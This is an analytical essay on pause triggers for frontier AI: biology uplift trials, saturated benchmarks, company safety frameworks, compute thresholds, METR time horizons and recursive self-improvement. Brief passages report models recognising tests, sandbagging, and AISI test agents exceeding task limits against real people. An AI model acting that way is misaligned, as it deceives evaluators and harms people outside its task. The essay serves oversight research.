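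*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, supports the second explanation, at least in part. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a library and then assemble them. The original coding showed 56 people in the model group requesting the right materials and only 12 finishing, which suggested that the rest lacked the manual skill. The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked.

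On that count the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Many of the failures came at a step that needs only a computer, where a model would be expected to help most, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They acknowledge that the people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that the 2025 result holds for the models of late 2026.

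The newer evidence comes mainly from computer-based tasks. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection ran a trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but notes that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that nobody checked whether the plans would work. The trial therefore supports the conclusion only weakly and would not meet a rule-out standard. Reflection has begun laboratory trials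 for more capable models.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Biology tests have saturated quickly. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench*, which major AI firms use. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of more than 1,900 tasks, replaced an earlier version on which models had come close to the maximum score, or beaten humans, in several categories.

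Saturation matters because the quick biology tests were mostly useful for ruling out danger when a model scored low. A model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. The laboratory trial showed that a high score doesn't establish the danger. Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity" because its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high.

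The obvious remedy is to run more trials with people, but these are slow. METR notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. If a capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier examples, it would double about twice in that time. A trigger based on the results would therefore have to be set at about a quarter of the danger level, before allowing any time to respond.

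METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests, which developers would still run on every model. The post limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards if the model is behind its own interface, but not once people have downloaded it. The post also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because the recent filters for dangerous biological and chemical content probably took months to develop. Building safeguards early would shorten the response time for a pause trigger.

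### Abilities that testers miss

Saturated tests tend to produce false alarms, at least under a rule-out standard, while poor elicitation leads to missed alarms. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that it was unlikely to have badly underestimated a model. But a company is not well placed to judge what it would have found with better methods, and the missing techniques were well known.

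Trials with people have a similar problem, because they measure the participants' skill with a model as well as the model's ability. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. METR adds that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Even a test that is accurate at release can therefore underestimate what criminals will be able to do once they have learned to use the model.

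A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues found that this is happening more often. Testers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but that may get harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

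Test recognition matters most for tests of behaviour, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. For capability tests, the worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A low score is fairly good evidence of low ability if the model rarely suspects it is being tested. A model that often suspects this might not be sandbagging, but testers need some other reason to believe its score.

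Testing can also stop. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond the limits of their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A framework needs a rule for such gaps, since a missing test counts against the model under a rule-out standard but lets work continue under an ordinary threshold.

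### Why capability is only a proxy for risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that risk also depends on how many malicious people might use a model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

A capability test gives a model the same score no matter how many groups are trying to build a weapon, but the risk depends on that number. Suppose a model doubles a group's chance of success, from 1% to 2%. If one group tries each year, the yearly chance of at least one success rises by one percentage point. If 20 groups try independently, it rises by 15 points, from 18% to 33%.

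The alternative to a capability trigger is a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use these routinely. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support them. A company that had to keep its estimate below a fixed number would also have a reason to underestimate the risk.

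They therefore recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. The company would base its decisions mainly on that level, the capability threshold. Compute thresholds, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, would serve only as an initial filter for models that need a closer look.

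This order seems right for pause triggers too. It forces a company to justify its threshold, and it gives outsiders a reason to ask for a different one when circumstances change. If more groups are trying to build weapons, the threshold should come down even if no model has improved. Koessler and colleagues report that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict or too lax.

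### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's policy had many of these difficulties. The 2023 version promised a pause if safeguards were not ready in time, and it grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, because the company hoped to know more by the time it needed them. The company also expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to press other developers and governments to act.

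The third level worked roughly as planned, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready in May 2025 and could afford them. The next thresholds were harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause.

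Competition was the main reason, and the difficulty of judging thresholds was another. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution, but this uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the top level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

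Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company does promise to keep its third-level safeguards, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. The recommendations still include a form of the rule-out standard, under which developers should make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

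Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Williams and Freund think the company let its commitment appear more binding than it was and failed to correct the impression, and they understand why some people now doubt its newer promises. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release will not have the same effect. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

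The main reply is that keeping the commitment would have left Anthropic to either pause and fall behind or invoke the exception for competitors. Invoking the exception would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the commitment openly avoided both, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

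This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't fully address what was lost when version 3.0 let the company go ahead without invoking an exception. Under the second version, invoking the exception would have been visible, and Anthropic had said it would then press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, still describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and release. Both concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such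 a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

These are still pause triggers, but they depend on evidence about competitors as well as on what a model can do. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. It no longer has to pause if it finds that a model could help novices build biological weapons, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

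### How precisely frameworks state their triggers

Anthropic's policy was more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

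These totals also cover many things other than triggers, such as audits and staff training, so the criteria that correspond to the parts of a pause trigger are more informative here.

| Part of the trigger | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Threshold, in words | Best score 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| Threshold, in numbers | Eight of twelve companies at 10% or below |
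| How well safeguards must work, in numbers | No company above 10% for safeguards against misuse |
| Who decides whether to proceed, and how | Ten of twelve at 50% or above |
| Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50%, the other eight at 25% or below |

Companies are much clearer about who will decide on a pause than about what would trigger one. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much uplift is meaningful. Their commitments to halt also have gaps. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a competitor's model has the same ability. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

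Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. They graded what the documents contain, so a company with careful internal practices would score badly if its document was vague, and a precise threshold would score well even if it was set in the wrong place. The standard is also deliberately ambitious. Precise numbers are not always better, either, and Anthropic, for example, could not support its sixfold margin.

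Vague thresholds are easier for a company to move without anyone noticing, and two companies loosened their wording while Stelling and colleagues were working. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI published no explanation with the change, though the timing doesn't prove that Grok 4's results caused it.

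## Triggers that fire on forecasts and trends

A forecast trigger fires on a prediction or an extrapolated trend, so it can fire while a model is still being planned, whereas a capability trigger can fire only after a developer has built and tested the model. A forecast trigger can also be more precise than a threshold such as "meaningful uplift", because compute and trends are expressed in numbers. However, whoever sets the trigger has to assume how those numbers relate to danger, and others can dispute that assumption.

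### Compute thresholds

The earliest warning comes from the size of a training run. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, using a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns) on 17 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 10^25 floating-point operations, which is the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to stop development.

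A trigger that did require a halt at 10^25 FLOP would have fired far too often. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. The same trigger could also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with an eighth of the compute (the range runs from about 30% down to 4%). Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make the trigger more likely to miss a dangerous model.

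### METR's time horizon

Trends in test scores stay closer to the abilities that matter. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

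chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

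By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that fitting other reasonable curves to the data would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

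METR raised this ceiling in November by publishing results from an updated set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR raised the ceiling partly by relying on estimates, rather than measurements, of how long most of the new tasks take humans.

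Earlier doubling times were longer. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole record and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

### Halting at two months

A May 2026 proposal would pause development once an independent body determined that METR's 50% horizon had passed two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher working without AI takes to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. According to the proposal, the number is somewhat arbitrary, but having a concrete commitment matters more.

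Two months is about 340 working hours. Starting from 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement in May, the horizon has to double log₂(340/16) = 4.4 times to reach that. By the lead-time formula, this takes about 18 months if the doubling time is four months, or 31 months if it is METR's original estimate of seven. By November the starting point had risen to about 40 hours, leaving 3.1 doublings.

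| Doubling time | From 16 hours in May 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16 months (September 2027) | 11 months (October 2027) |
| 4 months | 18 months (November 2027) | 12 months (November 2027) |
| 7 months | 31 months (December 2028) | 22 months (September 2028) |

The new starting value hardly changes the dates on the faster trends. The choice of trend still moves the date by almost a year.

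Forecasters disagree about whether the trend will slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November update shows no sign of that yet. Other forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to come faster than the last, because an AI that could do any task would have an infinite horizon. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

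The growth rate of METR's time horizon is better established than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or four months of growth at the latest pace and eight at the slowest. A trigger set at a particular horizon would be subject to this error.

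The forecast also depends on how two months is converted to hours. The proposal allowed roughly two years to prepare, at a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to two months takes 15 months if two months means 340 working hours, but 23 months if it means about 1,460 clock hours.

Measuring a two-month horizon would also require tasks of about that length and longer. Paying several experts to spend two months on each would be slow and expensive, so evaluators would probably rely on estimated times. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, skips some models, and publishes a horizon only once the model is public. A trigger based on METR's published figures could not stop a developer from finishing a model and using it internally, so the independent body would need access before release.

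Nobody knows which horizon is dangerous. One candidate is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon this would take, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If danger began there, and if 50% and 80% horizons were the same and doubled every 3.6 months, a trigger set at a two-month horizon would have given 15 months of warning on the old estimate and nine on the new one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to this milestone.

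### What the trend line leaves out

Extrapolating a trend in AI time horizons means assuming that each doubling is much like the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so growth in time horizons up to 30 minutes is weak evidence of how they will grow beyond that.

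Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so there may be no fact about whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This is a serious problem for predicting what AI will be like in 2030. It matters less for a trigger, which needs only a score that AI systems reliably reach before they become dangerous. But setting the trigger "three doublings early" assumes that each doubling of the score reflects a similar increase in capability.

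The tasks are also tidier than real work, because METR needs to score most of them automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest pace. Some of the gap may reflect workplace tasks that were impossible to begin with, and Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from a different index of capability. Still, OpenAI found that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

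METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal called the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

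Whether this gap makes a horizon trigger fire too early depends on the reference harm. If the danger is AI that runs a research programme, which takes judgement, the trigger may well be early. An attacker's program can check whether it got in, so for hacking the tidy tasks are probably a fair guide, and the trigger could even be late.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the early 2020s. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Models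 from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

Some recent expectations about the pace of AI progress were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. At those rates, something predicted for a year ahead would arrive after 16 to 18 months.

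*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate in case the faster recent trend continued. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by November the best models were at about 40, the top of the range.

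These errors in forecasting the time horizon are small enough for a trigger to be useful. The gap between 24 and 40 hours is three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the current pace. A developer could allow for an error of that size by setting the trigger one doubling lower. People seem able to forecast next year's test scores to within several months if they give enough weight to the recent trend.

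Forecasts of what the scores will lead to are much less stable. In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would have AI so good at research that the company would prefer to dismiss its human researchers and rely on the AI alone. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this in 2027. They had changed their minds because of new evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Forecasters should update on evidence, but if a trigger had required action 18 months before the forecast date, that action would have gone from not yet due to overdue in three months.

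Harm is harder still to predict, and the novice laboratory trial surprised most of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues had surveyed.

### When informed forecasters disagree

A probability estimate can include information that a trend line leaves out. A government might, for example, agree to act if a panel of forecasters or a prediction market put the chance of some event above 30%. It would have to choose which forecasters or market to rely on.

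In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Three days later he hosted a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Both follow the field closely and had seen the same results, yet their dates are a decade apart.

Part of that gap arises because they were forecasting different events. Superintelligence could arrive well before machines do every job, since full automation also needs robots. The difference is smaller when they forecast the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it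 above 50%. The two agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that either number calls for a serious plan.

The disagreement about timing can still determine whether a trigger fires. In the earlier example, where catastrophe is 25 times as bad as a pause, pausing is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 4%. If one intelligence explosion in ten would end in catastrophe, Erdil's forecast implies a 2% chance and Kokotajlo's at least 5%, so only Kokotajlo's would justify a pause. If half would end in catastrophe, both forecasts would justify one. The disagreement therefore matters most to people who think an intelligence explosion would probably go well.

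Other forecasts are hard to combine with these because they concern different events. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. This pause would be based on a forecast, but people could check whether the condition for ending it had been met.

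In a prediction market, everyone would at least bet on the same wording. But if the market price can trigger a pause and traders expect the pause to work, they will bet against the disaster, and the price may never reach the threshold. The usual remedy is to make the bets conditional on no pause, much as Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the trigger then fires, the condition fails, the market refunds the bets, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

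### What weather forecasts have that AI forecasts lack

Humanitarian agencies already release money on forecasts alone. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2015) describes the approach. A Red Cross society, for instance, agrees in advance on a forecast probability of flooding, an action such as handing out water-purification tablets, and a fund to pay for it. When the forecast passes the agreed level, the fund pays without further debate. The agency accepts that it will sometimes act when no flood follows. If an action costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 40 in a flood, it is worth taking whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 25%, even though nearly three in four alarms may then be false.

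Later evaluations suggest that this can work. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh as severe floods approached. Pople, Hill and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. They mainly compared these households with ones that received nothing, so the result is stronger evidence for sending cash than for sending it early.

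The method depends above all on repeated events. Rivers flood often enough for forecasters to check whether their forecasts are calibrated, meaning that floods follow about 30% of the time when they forecast a 30% chance. Agencies can run a forecasting system on past years and count how many false alarms a given threshold would have produced. They also know roughly what water level does damage, and the tablets are cheap and can be kept for the next flood. A false alarm doesn't give a rival an advantage, and the forecast doesn't affect the rainfall.

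No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for forecasts of one, and an agreement to tolerate three false alarms in four would have no data behind it. Halting development is also expensive, and the people who would have to halt often produce or fund the evidence.

Test scores are the exception, because new models arrive every few months and anyone can compare a forecast of their horizons with the result. Forecasters could therefore build a track record like those flood agencies use. Such forecasts would be reliable enough to trigger cheap preparations, such as commissioning a laboratory trial or starting work on safeguards six months before a model is likely to need them. If a forecast proved too early, the developer would lose little, because it would probably need the trial results and safeguards for a later model.

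## Triggers that fire when AI speeds up AI research

Capability tests and forecasts both give less warning once AI starts to speed up the research that produces the next AI. At the extreme, this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Amodei said in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon.

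Under the lead-time formula, a developer that doubles its research speed gets half as much warning from every trigger it has set, but still takes as long to respond.

The speedup can also compound. Suppose capability doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The first three doublings then take 9.8 months instead of 12, and any number of doublings takes less than 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months in total. A trigger that fires at the start therefore gives less than 20 months' warning before capability reaches any given level, and one that fires five doublings later gives at most about six and a half months. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or new ideas would interrupt the series at some point, but possibly not until capability had passed the danger level.

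A developer needs to know when its research is speeding up, because every other trigger it has set will then fire too late.

### OpenAI's two-part threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which dates from April 2025, has both a leading and a lagging indicator. A model reaches the threshold if it can fully automate AI research, and either indicator is enough to show this. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must sustain that pace, for example four weeks per generation, "sustainably for several months". If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

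OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may change. The company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Its model Astra reached that level for cyberattacks in September.

The lagging indicator appears after AI research has sped up, but the harm OpenAI has in mind comes later still, when progress is so fast that the company can no longer spot new risks or be sure of keeping control of the system. Both indicators could therefore come before this harm, but the lagging one may give little warning.

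If "several months" means six, the model makes 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator fires. At four weeks per generation, those six months produce six generations of models. If capability doubled every seven months at the 2024 pace, 30 months of progress is 4.3 doublings, or a 20-fold increase. If it doubled every four months, the increase is about 180-fold. Any danger that requires less progress than that would arrive before the trigger fired. If "several" means three, the model makes 15 months of progress instead of 30.

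These figures exclude progress made while the pace was still rising. If the pace had climbed steadily from normal to five times normal over the previous year, that year would have added another 36 months' worth of normal progress.

### Objections to the threshold

A May 2026 critique of OpenAI's threshold made four main objections and also proposed halting at a two-month time horizon. One objection was that both indicators fire too late, since even the leading one is met only when a model does research better than the best humans.

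OpenAI could best reply that its framework contains earlier steps. At the High level, a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the company must then meet a higher security standard. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. These precautions are sensible, but none of them requires anyone to stop, so the complaint still holds for the pause.

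The critique also objected that the terms are undefined. OpenAI doesn't specify what counts as a generation, how to tell whether two advances are equivalent, or how to test for a superhuman scientist. OpenAI could point out that it bases these decisions on all the available evidence, and that any exact metric written in 2025 might be obsolete by now. A loosely worded threshold can also cover a speedup that appears where nobody planned to measure it. But it is easy to dispute whether such a threshold has been crossed, including for people who want to continue development.

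According to the critique, measurement error might hide even a fivefold speedup, because Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress has a wide range. That seems overstated, since at five times the pace, Epoch's halving time of eight months would shrink to about seven weeks, far outside its range of 5 to 14 months. However, Epoch's estimate draws on many years of models, and OpenAI would have only a few months of data.

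Another complaint was that OpenAI certifies itself. In the GPT-5.5 safety report, self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluator listed. A practical reason is that most of the evidence about a company's research speed is inside the company. OpenAI's framework allows for outside evaluation where it is "available and feasible". METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 showed that it is feasible if the company grants enough access, so the complaint now looks stronger than it did in May.

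The last complaint concerned a clause that lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI has a better answer to this complaint, because the clause sets conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. The announcement would at least let outsiders see that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards. But OpenAI makes the judgements itself, and because the halt lasts only until it has specified good enough safeguards, a lower standard could end the halt sooner.

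### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic also has a two-part threshold for AI research, but it requires a much smaller speedup. The company has changed both parts since it introduced them in October 2024.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Superhuman research scientist | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
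| Pace of progress | Five times that of 2024 | Twice the 2018–2024 average | Twice the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI |
| Evidence of pace | Sustained for several months | Observed or projected | Observed or expected |
| Consequence | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Planned safeguards and reports; delay only under conditions that depend on competitors |

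The ability part is now far harder to meet, because a model would have to replace Anthropic's entire research staff. Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 met the earlier version.

Anthropic's test for the pace of progress is more careful than it was. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

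Doubling the overall rate of AI progress can require algorithms to improve three times as fast. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which would normally take three years.

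*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to speed up algorithmic progress. Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. By the same arithmetic, without the adjustment for easy ideas, OpenAI's fivefold pace would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast and researchers to work about 80 times as fast.

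This is a good reason to prefer the lower threshold, because by the time overall progress has doubled, AI may already have transformed the work inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that have less demanding consequences.

### Measuring the speedup from inside

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains several measurements that could serve as earlier thresholds. The most widely quoted is that a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

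If coding is half of a researcher's work, nothing else has sped up, and the two halves combine as in a standard economic model, eight times the code yields roughly √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output. If AI also takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to √4 = 2. A company could easily monitor lines of code every day, and a jump would be a good reason to investigate. But the line count would make a poor threshold for a pause, because staff could raise or lower it without changing how much research they do.

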